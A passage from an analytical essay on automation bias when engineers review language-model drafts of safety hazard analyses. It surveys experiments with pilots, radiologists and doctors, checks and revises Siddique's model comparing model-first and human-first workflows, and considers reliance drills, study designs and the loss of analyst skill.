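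Automation bias can occur even without a starting number. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two errors that this bias causes. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow the machine without checking, or even despite contrary evidence. Siddique reports that Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced such errors to how human attention works, not merely to carelessness.

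### Perfect gauges and a fallible aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They followed a moving circle with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

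| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People did much worse with the aid on the few events where it failed, but it raised their overall score because it was right about the other 88. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treats the result as a warning about modern cockpits, despite the higher overall score.

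The students relied on the aid even though they believed it missed some events. On average, they thought it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both types.

Professional pilots did no better in a simulator, where nearly all of them shut down an engine after a warning system falsely reported a fire in it, according to Aviation Today. They could have checked five other indicators, and they later said the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An analyst's sincere statement that they checked every row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

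### One false hazard and one missing hazard

Suppose a model's draft for the water heater contains both of the unsafe control actions worked out by hand, plus a third entry in which water flows out faster than it flows in and the little that remains in the tank overheats. The draining tank is a false hazard, because in the description water flows out at the same rate as it flows in. The draft also omits a real hazard, the stuck switch that keeps the heater on after the signal stops.

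An analyst who approves the draining tank makes a commission error. The result is probably an unneeded water-level sensor, although approving a false entry can do real harm if the entry lists something as safe. If the analyst instead fails to notice that the switch is missing, which is an omission error, nobody designs a safeguard against it.

A review should catch the draining tank more readily, because that claim is on the page and nothing there mentions a switch.

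In the cockpit experiment, the students followed 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions but missed only 41 percent of the events it failed to announce. The screen still showed all of those events, for instance as a gauge in the red. Analysts get no such cue when a hazard is missing from a list, so they may well miss a larger share.

The closest evidence from engineering comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs either from scratch or starting from a ChatGPT review that they could freely change and extend. Developers who started from scratch commented on widely varying parts of the code. Those who started from ChatGPT's review tended to stay with the places it had already flagged, and they did not find more of the serious problems than those who started from scratch. If hazard reviewers behave the same way, five of them given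 the same draft will mostly comment on the same rows.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Experience protects people from this bias to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

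| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A HARA grade is a similar judgement on a short scale, so an analyst who sees the model's grade first could easily be misled in the same way. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a language model would also have given an argument for each rating.

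Wrong advice from language models can mislead doctors too. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial in which 44 doctors worked on six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI beforehand, so general training did not fully protect them.

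Dell'Acqua and colleagues had already found the same thing with business problems in 2023. They studied 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. Siddique reports that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the model's abilities. A model from December 2026 would probably solve that task, so the experiment is no longer a guide to where models fail, but it still shows that well-paid professionals will accept a plausible wrong answer.

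The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they liked AI. An analyst faces the same kind of extra effort if they can approve a row with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it.

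Evidence from everyday practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who did not. The researchers also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Wholesale copying should have made the notes differ, so this is good evidence against it. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because a few missed diagnoses would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

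### Would safety analysts behave like this?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether safety analysts miss more hazards when given a model's hazard list with known gaps than when they have no list. The claim that a model's draft biases them is therefore extrapolated from other tasks. Siddique estimates that engineers who review a model's draft spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort verifying it, which leaves 30 to 40 percent for finding what it lacks. These figures and the other values in Siddique's formal model of these effects are informed guesses.

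There are good reasons to expect the same errors in hazard analysis. Students, pilots, radiologists and software developers all make them, so they probably don't depend on the details of one job. People also defer more to a machine when its answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Hazard analysis is an extreme case because it has no answer key.

However, the students in the cockpit had seconds to respond while also attending to a joystick, and an analyst may have days. A radiologist also has to choose one rating, so accepting the suggested one rules out the others, whereas an analyst can add the stuck switch to the heater's list without contradicting any row already there.

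Having several people on a safety team may help less than expected. In a later experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and had arithmetic problems to solve. Pairs made as many errors as people flying alone. A second analyst who is busy with another project may likewise do little to reduce errors.

The bias very probably exists in hazard analysis, but nobody knows how large it is. The 41 percent figure from the cockpit is not an estimate of what analysts miss.

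### Deciding before seeing the answer

The most direct remedy is for analysts to write down their own answer before they see the model's. Bengio and colleagues report that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract the tendency to anchor on a first suggestion. Requiring this step may be especially useful for people who would not think deliberately on their own. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as finding that people less inclined to think hard are more likely to over-rely on AI.

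The benefit of answering before seeing the model's answer does not always show up in the results. In a 2026 study by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 doctors diagnosed invented cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85 percent on average. The others scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the model's answer. The difference between 85 and 82 was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 87 percent, so following it was usually a good idea, and we learn little from the trial about what happens when the model is wrong.

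Seeing a model's answer can mislead doctors even after they have given their own. Doctors who answered first and then saw the model's output improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Of these 43 doctors, 14 asked the model nothing beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed an answer.

The model can also anchor on the person's answer. In a sample of cases where the doctors answered first, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model went first. A hazard team that wants an independent second list should give the model the system description without the team's list.

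Answering first took the doctors 688 seconds per case instead of 631. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 percent, when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The extra time would be much greater in hazard analysis, where writing one's own list is most of the work. A team could limit it by deciding before seeing the model's answer only on the worst hazards and on every risk grade, since a grade takes a minute to write down.

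### Explanations, labels and signatures

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It is therefore safer to ask the model which sentence in the description supports each row, as in the separate check of safeguards, than to ask it to explain the row. The model would find no such sentence for the draining tank, but the question does not help with the missing switch.

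Confidence labels have the same limitation, since a hazard missing from the list cannot be labeled. Displaying uncertainty affects how much people rely on AI, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, but reliable uncertainty estimates are still hard to compute for language models. A wrong row could therefore be marked "high confidence", which is worse than leaving it unmarked.

A simpler label says only that a model wrote the row. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers looked for planted faults in code, some of which had a header naming a fictional AI tool. As the title indicates, reviewers spent more time on the labeled code but did not scrutinize it more. Such labels are useful for tracing where a row came from, but a team shouldn't expect them to improve the review.

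Many companies would rely on accountability by having an engineer sign the analysis. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. These results suggest that requiring a signature achieves little if the person signing sees it as a formality. They don't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful people may feel more accountable.

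In the experiment with 144 students, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must, and taught a third about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively, and only the trained group did significantly better than the others. The students made 1.85 omission errors on average, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction reduced neither kind of error.

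If this transfers, a morning of training on automation bias will help analysts strike out the draining tank but not find the switch. Alberdi et al. (2009) also note that training and changes in procedure, the usual responses to "over-reliance", do not address all of its causes. One cause may even be reasonable. If an aid flags 94 percent of events, the absence of an alert is evidence that nothing is wrong, so a sensible person will look less often.

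### Rejecting good advice

Countermeasures can also go too far, since people sometimes make too little use of a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model gained little from it, perhaps because they did not know how to question it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may avoid a system after seeing it make mistakes, or because they overestimate their own ability.

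People are also biased without a model. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and another group the same product in descending order. The median estimates were 512 and 2,250, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had anchored on the first few steps of their own calculation. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that confirmation bias makes engineers miss many failures, and that a model can help them get around it. They did not test this, but it is plausible for an analyst who has worked on the same heater for ten years.

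*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the case for accepting an imperfect aid with a short calculation. If a person finds 80 percent of hazards and a model finds 70 percent, and they miss hazards independently, the share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

Automation bias undermines the independence. A person who has seen the model's list will probably miss more than 20 percent of the hazards that are not on it. But suppose the figure rises to 50 percent. Then both miss

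0.5 × 0.3 = 15%,

which is still better than the 20 percent that the person would miss alone. The model makes things worse only if the person overlooks more than two thirds of the hazards that the model left out. This assumes that the person keeps every real hazard the model found, and that the ones it left out are no more serious than the rest. A model that finds only minor hazards could therefore do harm long before that point.

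### Planting errors on purpose

A team can measure its own bias by planting errors in the model's draft. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal, "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether staff rely too much on an AI system. They cite no evidence that the drills reduce automation bias, but a team would at least learn how often it misses the model's errors.

If a company plants only false entries in a drill, its reviewers will get good at striking things out, and the drill will reward the suspicion that makes people reject good advice. A better drill uses an old design whose hazards the company knows well. Someone outside the review adds a few false hazards, deletes some real ones, and leaves in a few that are real but surprising. The drill then measures how many false hazards the reviewers accept, how many deleted ones they restore, and how many surprising ones they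 wrongly remove. The altered draft must never get into the files for a real system.

It makes sense to run the drill early because, as Bengio and colleagues note, people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Ten flawless drafts in a row would train an analyst much as the ten correct suggestions trained the radiologists. The drill takes perhaps half a day of several experts' time. Ten deleted hazards give only a rough estimate of the share of missing hazards that reviewers restore, but that estimate can replace the guess in the calculation above. If the model finds 70 percent of hazards, reviewers who restore fewer than a third of the deleted ones would probably have done better without the draft.

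## How much does it matter who goes first?

Siddique calculates in *The Competence Shadow* that the order matters a great deal. An analyst who would find 85 percent of the hazards alone finds 90 percent if a model looks for gaps afterwards, but only 68 percent if the same model writes the first draft. Siddique chose numbers that seemed consistent with research on automation bias, but did not measure them. Only some of the conclusions hold with other plausible numbers. For example, the two workflows perform about equally if time is cut by the same amount in both.

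### From 30 hazards to three

The "competence shadow" is Siddique's name for the way a model's draft narrows what people think of. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and the model finds 65. Working alone, an analyst who finds 85 percent of hazards would find about 30 of the 35 the model missed. Siddique assumes four mechanisms shrink this number when the analyst reads the draft first.

| Mechanism | Share that remains | Missing hazards the analyst still adds |
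|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8 |
| Framing: the draft limits where the analyst looks | 0.8 | 23.8 |
| Attention: most of the effort goes into checking existing rows | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| Doubt: the analyst drops ideas that the model did not have | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Time: a manager shortens the schedule because a draft exists | 0.6 | 3.0 |

These three hazards bring the model's 65 to 68, which is 17 fewer than the analyst would have found alone. Attention seems to cause most of the loss, but the size of its effect depends on its place in the table. It removes 17 hazards when listed second and would remove only seven if listed last.

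As a formula, let h be the share of hazards that a person finds alone and m the share that the model finds. The combined effect of framing, attention and doubt is s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and the time cut is t = 0.6. A hazard gets into the final analysis if the model finds it, or if the model misses it and the analyst finds it anyway:

Model-first = m + (1 − m) × s × t × h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 68%.

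### The other three workflows

In the human-first workflow, the analyst finds 85 hazards before any draft exists, and 15 remain. The model could find about ten of these. Siddique assumes that it loses 30 percent of them to reverse anchoring, which means that the model follows the analyst's way of dividing up the system and overlooks what lies outside it. The analyst then accepts 70 percent of the model's correct suggestions, so the model adds about five hazards:

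Human-first = h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × m ≈ 90%.

In the independent parallel workflow, three people and the model each write their own analysis. Siddique assumes that people and models tend to fail together on 30 percent of hazards, and that everyone misses 40 percent of these. The team loses one of the other hazards only if all three people and the model happen to miss it:

Independent parallel = 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × (1 − h)³ × (1 − m) ≈ 88%.

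A model that does only clerical work can still cause harm if a clerical task contains a safety judgement. For example, it might shorten "too long when the incoming water is at 60 degrees" to "too long". Siddique assumes a 3 percent chance of error on half of the hazards:

Clerical work only = h × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 84%.

If the chance of error rises to 15 percent, the result falls to 79 percent. Siddique therefore wants someone to review where a team draws the line between clerical work and safety reasoning.

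### Three people against one

The 88 percent figure comes from three people and the 68 percent from one, but Siddique attributes the whole gap to the workflow. Even if the model finds nothing (m = 0), the independent parallel formula gives 87.8 percent. By this calculation, a model that finds 65 percent of hazards adds one or two hazards in a thousand to what three people find without it.

To compare like with like, we can give the model's draft to three reviewers instead of one. The chance that all three overlook a missing hazard is (1 − s × t × h)³, so

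Model-first with three reviewers = 0.65 + 0.35 × [1 − (1 − 0.0857)³] ≈ 73%.

The gap between the workflows is then 15 points instead of 20. It could be somewhat larger, because the formula assumes that the reviewers search independently, and they may not if they start from the same draft.

The independent parallel formula gives 84 percent for one person and the model working separately, and 77.5 percent for one person without the model, so the model adds almost seven points. The 84 percent can't be fairly compared with the 85 percent the person finds alone, because the formula subtracts shared blind spots on top of the 15 percent the person misses. The 88 percent for independent work and the 90 percent for human-first therefore have different baselines, and the two-point difference between them doesn't show which works better.

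### An equal cut in time

The human-first formula has no time cut, although Siddique's comparison counts one of the four mechanisms as still active in that workflow. A manager who knows that a model will look for gaps afterwards has much the same reason to shorten the schedule as one who already has a draft. Siddique's example is a cut from 40 hours to 24. If an analyst with 60 percent of the time finds 60 percent as much, h falls from 0.85 to 0.51:

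Human-first with the time cut = 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 67%.

The order has stopped mattering. The table shows the two workflows with equal time.

| Share of the normal time | Model-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 69% | 78% |
| 60% | 68% | 67% |

With these values, human-first stays ahead as long as people keep more than about 63 percent of their time. Cutting their time hardly affects model-first, because people contribute so little to its result. A company using model-first could therefore halve the review time and see almost no change in the worksheet. Siddique warns that schedules may keep getting shorter in this way because nobody can see the loss in quality.

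However, the assumption that 60 percent of the time yields 60 percent of the hazards may be too harsh, since analysts usually find the obvious hazards early. Suppose instead that each hour uncovers the same fraction of the hazards that are still left. An analyst who finds 85 percent in the full time then finds

1 − 0.15^0.6 ≈ 68%

in 60 percent of the time. Human-first comes to 78 percent. Under the same rule, a reviewer who spends 30 percent of the shortened time searching brings model-first to 71 percent, so human-first is ahead again.

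The better assumption depends on how the team works. A HAZOP team that goes through a plant node by node may run out of time before it reaches the last nodes, and it then misses hazards roughly in proportion to the time it lacks. A team that covers the whole system quickly and then goes deeper misses fewer.

### How good does the model have to be?

Model-first does no harm if its result is at least as good as the person's own. Setting the model-first formula equal to h and solving for m gives the break-even condition:

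m ≥ h × (1 − s × t) / (1 − s × t × h) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 ≈ 84%.

Siddique derives the same formula but puts the threshold at 74 percent, which must be a slip. With a model that finds 74 percent of hazards, the model-first workflow finds only 76 percent, well short of 85. The slip matters because Siddique wants assessors to compare a team's model with this threshold. A company whose model finds 78 percent would pass at 74 percent, and its analyses would get worse.

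A stronger model also changes the ranking. The table keeps all of Siddique's other values, including a time saving when the model goes first and none when a human does.

| Hazards the model finds | Model-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 90% |
| 80% | 82% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 92% |

Model-first outperforms human-first when the model finds more than about 91 percent of hazards. If human-first has its time cut by the same amount and results fall in proportion, the threshold drops to 63 percent.

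It seems odd that a person plus an excellent model should do worse than the model alone. The reason is that Siddique treats the model's suggestions differently in the two workflows. An analyst who reads a draft keeps every real hazard in it, while an analyst who has finished their own list rejects 30 percent of the real hazards that the model proposes. Reverse anchoring costs another 30 percent. Without these two losses, the human-first result is

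1 − (1 − h) × (1 − m) = 1 − 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 95%,

and model-first can't overtake it until the model finds everything. So the crossover at 91 percent comes from two assumed losses that a team can reduce. It can keep its own list from the model, and it can require a written reason before anyone rejects a suggestion.

The independent parallel formula does not work for strong models. Its result can never exceed 88 percent, because it fixes the shared blind spots at 12 percent of all hazards. If a model found 95 percent of hazards alone, the formula would wrongly give a lower figure after the team merged its list with three others. The percentage assigned to shared blind spots therefore has to shrink as models improve.

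### What would a current model score?

Siddique thinks current models fall well short of the break-even point for most safety analysis. That may have been true early in 2026, but no published study shows what share of hazards a current model finds, and the benchmarks mostly measure something else. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and the other models the malfunction and the resulting hazard in every case, so poor grades for rating risk are weak evidence of how many hazards GPT-5.5 would find by itself.

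Counting an AI tool's outputs doesn't help either. The STPA tool by Tetteh and colleagues, run with models from five vendors, produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but nobody knows how many there should have been. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin found too few industrial HAZOPs that could serve as a reference, so they compared workflows with one another and asked experts for their opinions.

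The closest available scores come from older models. ChatGPT found 11 of the 21 types of hazard (52 percent) that Lawani's construction students had found, and Chaudhary's five models found 30 percent of the hazards that experts had identified in photographs. The structured tool from Fraunhofer IKS also fell short of a list that experts had made alone. A model from December 2026 would very probably do better than all of these, and it could plausibly pass 84 percent on a well-documented system.

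A model is much less likely to find more than 91 percent of the hazards on a real plant, because some hazards depend on facts that nobody wrote down, such as where the fitter put the replacement thermometer. Suppose 10 of 100 hazards depend on such facts. A model that reads only the documents can't find more than 90 percent of the hazards, however good it is. If it finds 95 percent of the documented hazards, it finds 85.5 percent of the total. The company can raise the 90 percent limit by updating its drawings.

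The analyst's 85 percent is just as uncertain. The lists by Shebl's two hospital teams covered only 59 percent of the reported incidents. If an analyst working alone finds only 60 percent of hazards, human-first yields 73 percent and model-first 67 percent, so now even model-first is better than using no model. Siddique's main warning, that a model's draft can make an analysis worse than it would be without a model, therefore applies mostly to good analysts.

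### Do the four losses really multiply?

Siddique multiplies the values for framing, attention, doubt and time, which treats the four mechanisms as independent. They probably overlap. An analyst who spends most of the day checking rows has fewer ideas of their own, and so fewer ideas to doubt. If the overlap were complete and only the strongest mechanism counted, the reviewer would keep 30 percent of their ability instead of 10, and model-first would reach 74 percent, six points above Siddique's figure but still below 85. The mechanisms could also reinforce one another, for example if searching is the first thing a hurried reviewer gives up.

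Multiplication has already proved too optimistic in a related task. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 list the sensors, controllers and actuators in descriptions of technical systems, which is an early step of STPA. One request found 65.6 percent of the components on average. If four differently worded requests had missed components independently, together they would have found

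1 − 0.344⁴ ≈ 98.6%.

The four requests to one model actually found 92.1 percent of the components, so they missed more than five times as many as predicted. Chen and Fleming attribute the limit to the ambiguity of ordinary language, because asking again doesn't help much if a description is unclear. A person and a model should have less in common than four requests to one model, but an unclear description can mislead them both, which is a reason to treat the 95 percent for human-first without losses as an upper limit.

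The most direct evidence suggests that who goes first can matter far less than Siddique assumes. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an image-analysis program's conclusions from the start. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the program's conclusions.

Seeing the program first did make people more likely to report the findings it had flagged. They reported 71 percent of them, compared with 65 percent among those who diagnosed first. But the important number for hazard analysis is how many real findings people caught when the program had missed them. On the findings where experts rarely disagree, those who saw the program first caught 73 percent and those who diagnosed first caught 75 percent. The ratio is about 0.97, while Siddique's combined value for framing,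 attention and doubt is 0.168. With 0.97 and no time cut, model-first would reach 94 percent.

The 0.97 figure is unsuitable for use in a safety plan. The standard errors are 4 and 7 percentage points, and the radiologists had to consider all 33 findings on a form, so the program could not narrow where they looked. Hazard reviewers usually have no such form. Still, the contrast suggests that a reviewer who has to go through every part of the system, whatever the draft contains, may lose much less than one who only reads the draft.

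After seeing the program's output, the radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5 percent of the answers where they disagreed with it. This was partly good judgement, because the program was often wrong, but the rate is far below the 70 percent acceptance that Siddique assumes. If people accepted only 5 percent of the real hazards a model found, human-first would give 85.3 percent, and the model would be practically useless.

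Doctors were more willing to change their minds in the trial with GPT-4, where the order made no significant difference to the overall score. An earlier report of that trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), found that the group that saw the model's output first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and following the model usually helped in this trial, but the result is still evidence against a general rule that people should go first.

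Everett and colleagues also show that reverse anchoring is hard to prevent by instruction. They told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it still repeated all of the doctor's next steps in 52 percent of the sampled cases, compared with 24 percent when it had not seen them. These figures don't measure the size of reverse anchoring, because the model was supposed to offer seven next steps and the doctors only three, so it could repeat all three and still add four of its own. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier research on numerical estimates, models resisted an anchor when they were confident and moved toward it when they were not, even if their original answer was accurate. If the same holds for hazards, a model would be most likely to drop the unusual ones.

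### Trivial hazards and false ones

All four formulas give every hazard equal weight, so a scald counts the same as a puddle. Suppose ten of the 100 hazards could kill someone, and the model finds only three of these because the rest depend on how the plant's operators work in practice. A reviewer with Siddique's values finds, on average, less than one (0.6) of the other seven. If the model also finds 62 of the other 90 hazards, the team still finds 68 percent of all hazards, but it misses more than six of the ten deadly ones on average.

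The loss might also be smaller for serious hazards, perhaps because people think harder when more is at stake. In *Who Goes First?*, nearly all of the shift towards the program's answers came from findings that need no urgent treatment. For critical findings that the program had flagged, the two groups were almost equal, at 67 and 65 percent.

Siddique's formulas leave out false entries because he assumes that reviewers keep every real hazard and that a false one does no harm. A draft that listed every imaginable failure would include 100 percent of the hazards and get a perfect score. In practice, rejecting false entries takes time that reviewers need to search for hazards. At the best rate that Lee and colleagues found, 126 rows of a 200-row draft would be invalid, and rejecting them at three minutes each would take more than six hours.

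The attention value should therefore change with the quality of the draft. When the model is better, reviewers have less to reject and more time to search for missed hazards, but those who have learned to trust the model may not use that time to search. The ranking for stronger models doesn't account for either effect, so the crossover at 91 percent is less precise than it looks.

### What is left of the ranking

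One part of Siddique's argument doesn't depend on the assumed values. An analyst who finishes a full analysis and then only adds to it can't end up with fewer hazards than they would have found alone. A team that starts from the model's draft has no such guarantee, because it can count only on what the model found plus whatever the reviewers add. As long as good analysts find more than the model does, they should go first on the parts of a system where a missed hazard could kill someone.

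This guarantee requires time, and protecting that time matters more than the order. In the equal-time table, cutting the time to 60 percent lowers the human-first result by 23 points, while reversing the order at full time lowers it by 20. A company that introduces a human-first workflow but also cuts the hours by 40 percent may gain nothing from the change.

Siddique's advice to choose a workflow for each activity, instead of one for the whole project, is also sound, because the right choice depends on how the model compares with the person at that task. A model may well beat most analysts at listing the standard failures of a pump, but it cannot know about an undocumented repair.

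### How to measure the shadow

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers carry out hazard analyses under each workflow. The experiment would need several systems whose serious hazards are known from later incidents, analysts who have not seen those records, and random assignment to groups like these:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Works alone with the full time | The share of hazards a person finds (h) |
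| Works alone with 60 percent of the time | The real effect of a time cut |
| Reviews a model's draft with the full time | Framing, attention and doubt together (s) |
| Finishes an analysis, then sees the model's suggestions | The share of correct suggestions that people accept |

The researchers would also run the model many times, with and without the analysts' lists. The runs without the lists would show what share of the hazards the model finds by itself, and the difference between the two sets of runs would show how strong reverse anchoring is.

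To calculate s, they would look only at the hazards missing from the draft. If people working alone find 60 percent of these and reviewers of the draft find 15 percent, s is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Separating the three mechanisms takes more work. Screen recordings can show how much time analysts spend checking rows. Private notes of every idea, including those the analysts dropped, can show how often they drop ideas out of doubt. But writing these notes may make people search harder, so only some analysts should keep them.

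Incident records are incomplete, so a panel of experts would have to judge any hazards missing from them, without knowing which group had found each one. The panel should also grade severity and count the false entries that people accepted. People should decide which entries describe the same hazard, or at least check the software that does. Tetteh and colleagues compared lists from different models and found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower when they matched entries by shared words than by meaning.

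The experiment can't be small. If analysts in the same group typically differ by 15 points (one standard deviation), an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 10)² ≈ 35

people in each group, or about 140 in all. Having each analyst work on several systems would reduce this number. In the group that finishes an analysis first, the software should hide the model's output until the analyst has submitted their own list.

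A single company can't easily find 140 analysts, but it can roughly estimate how many missing hazards its own reviewers would restore by deleting some from a hazard list and having them review it. If the model finds 65 percent of hazards, reviewers have to restore about 57 percent of the missing ones to match an analyst who finds 85 percent alone. Siddique's values imply that reviewers restore 9 percent.

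## Do analysts lose skill when a model does part of the work?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry about operators of industrial plants who mostly watch a computer run the process and take over when it can't cope. These operators need to be more skilled than average when they take over, because something unusual has gone wrong, but automation has taken away the daily practice that made them good. An analyst who reviews a model's hazard list is in a similar position. The analyst must find the hazards the model missed, but no longer gets to practise on the easy ones.

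Bainbridge gives two reasons why the skill fades. People can quickly recall only what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching can't replace this practice. Bainbridge also feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

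Experienced analysts may lose practice, and beginners may never acquire the skill. Even if its analysts stay skilled, a company may also understand its own system less well, because nobody has worked through the analysis of this particular water heater.

The comparison with plant operators is limited because an operator may have only minutes to act, whereas an analyst can take days, look things up and ask a colleague. An analyst who has lost some skill may just be slower, but only if they notice that there is something to look up.

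### Insight or paperwork?

The fear that a company will understand less is the hardest to test, because nobody can tell from a finished hazard analysis how much insight the team gained into the system. Alexander (2026), a senior lecturer at the University of York, makes this point in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, arguing that hazard analysis is valuable for what people discover while doing it rather than for the hazard lists and other documents it produces. Alexander also considers some of the numbers in those documents to be of very doubtful validity.

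Suppose two companies have the same worksheet for the water heater, which calls for a separate cut-out sensor at the top of the tank. At one company, an engineer worked out that hot water rises and that the old thermometer could give the controller a misleading reading. At the other, a model wrote the row and an engineer approved it. Five years later, someone wants to fit a smaller tank with the sensor on the side. The first engineer knows what to ask about the change, but the second has to hope the worksheet explains why the sensor was at the top.

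One reply is that much of the work is clerical and teaches analysts little. Raeisdanaei and colleagues counted 320 loss scenarios for a small system, and an analyst surely learns less from the 200th than from the first ten. The table applies both views to the stages of an analysis.

| Stage | What the analyst can learn | What teaches little |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | The controller relies on one reading from one place in the tank | Drawing the diagram neatly |
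| List hazards | Which states of the tank could hurt someone | Numbering the hazards |
| Find causes | Hot water rises, so the thermometer can mislead | Creating a row for every combination |
| Rate risk | How often the incoming water reaches 60 degrees | Looking up the level that follows from the grades |
| Choose safeguards | The cut-out needs its own sensor | Copying the cut-out into every row it covers |
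| Record | Gaps in one's own reasoning | Formatting and templates |
| Review | What a colleague took for granted | Checking that every row links to a hazard |

Almost every stage contains both kinds of work, so a company can't divide the work by handing whole stages to the model. It is also hard to tell in advance which kind a task is. For example, explaining why a missing enable signal is "not applicable" leads an analyst to ask whether anything else heats the tank, even though the task looks like form-filling.

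But doing the work by hand doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks. Bainbridge points out that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who copies last year's HAZOP gains no insight, with or without AI. Alexander also undervalues the document somewhat, since the fitter who replaces the thermometer wasn't there for the analysis and needs the reason in writing. But for finding causes and choosing safeguards, where most of the discoveries happen, the argument seems right to both methodical analysts and sceptics of paperwork.

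### Nineteen endoscopists

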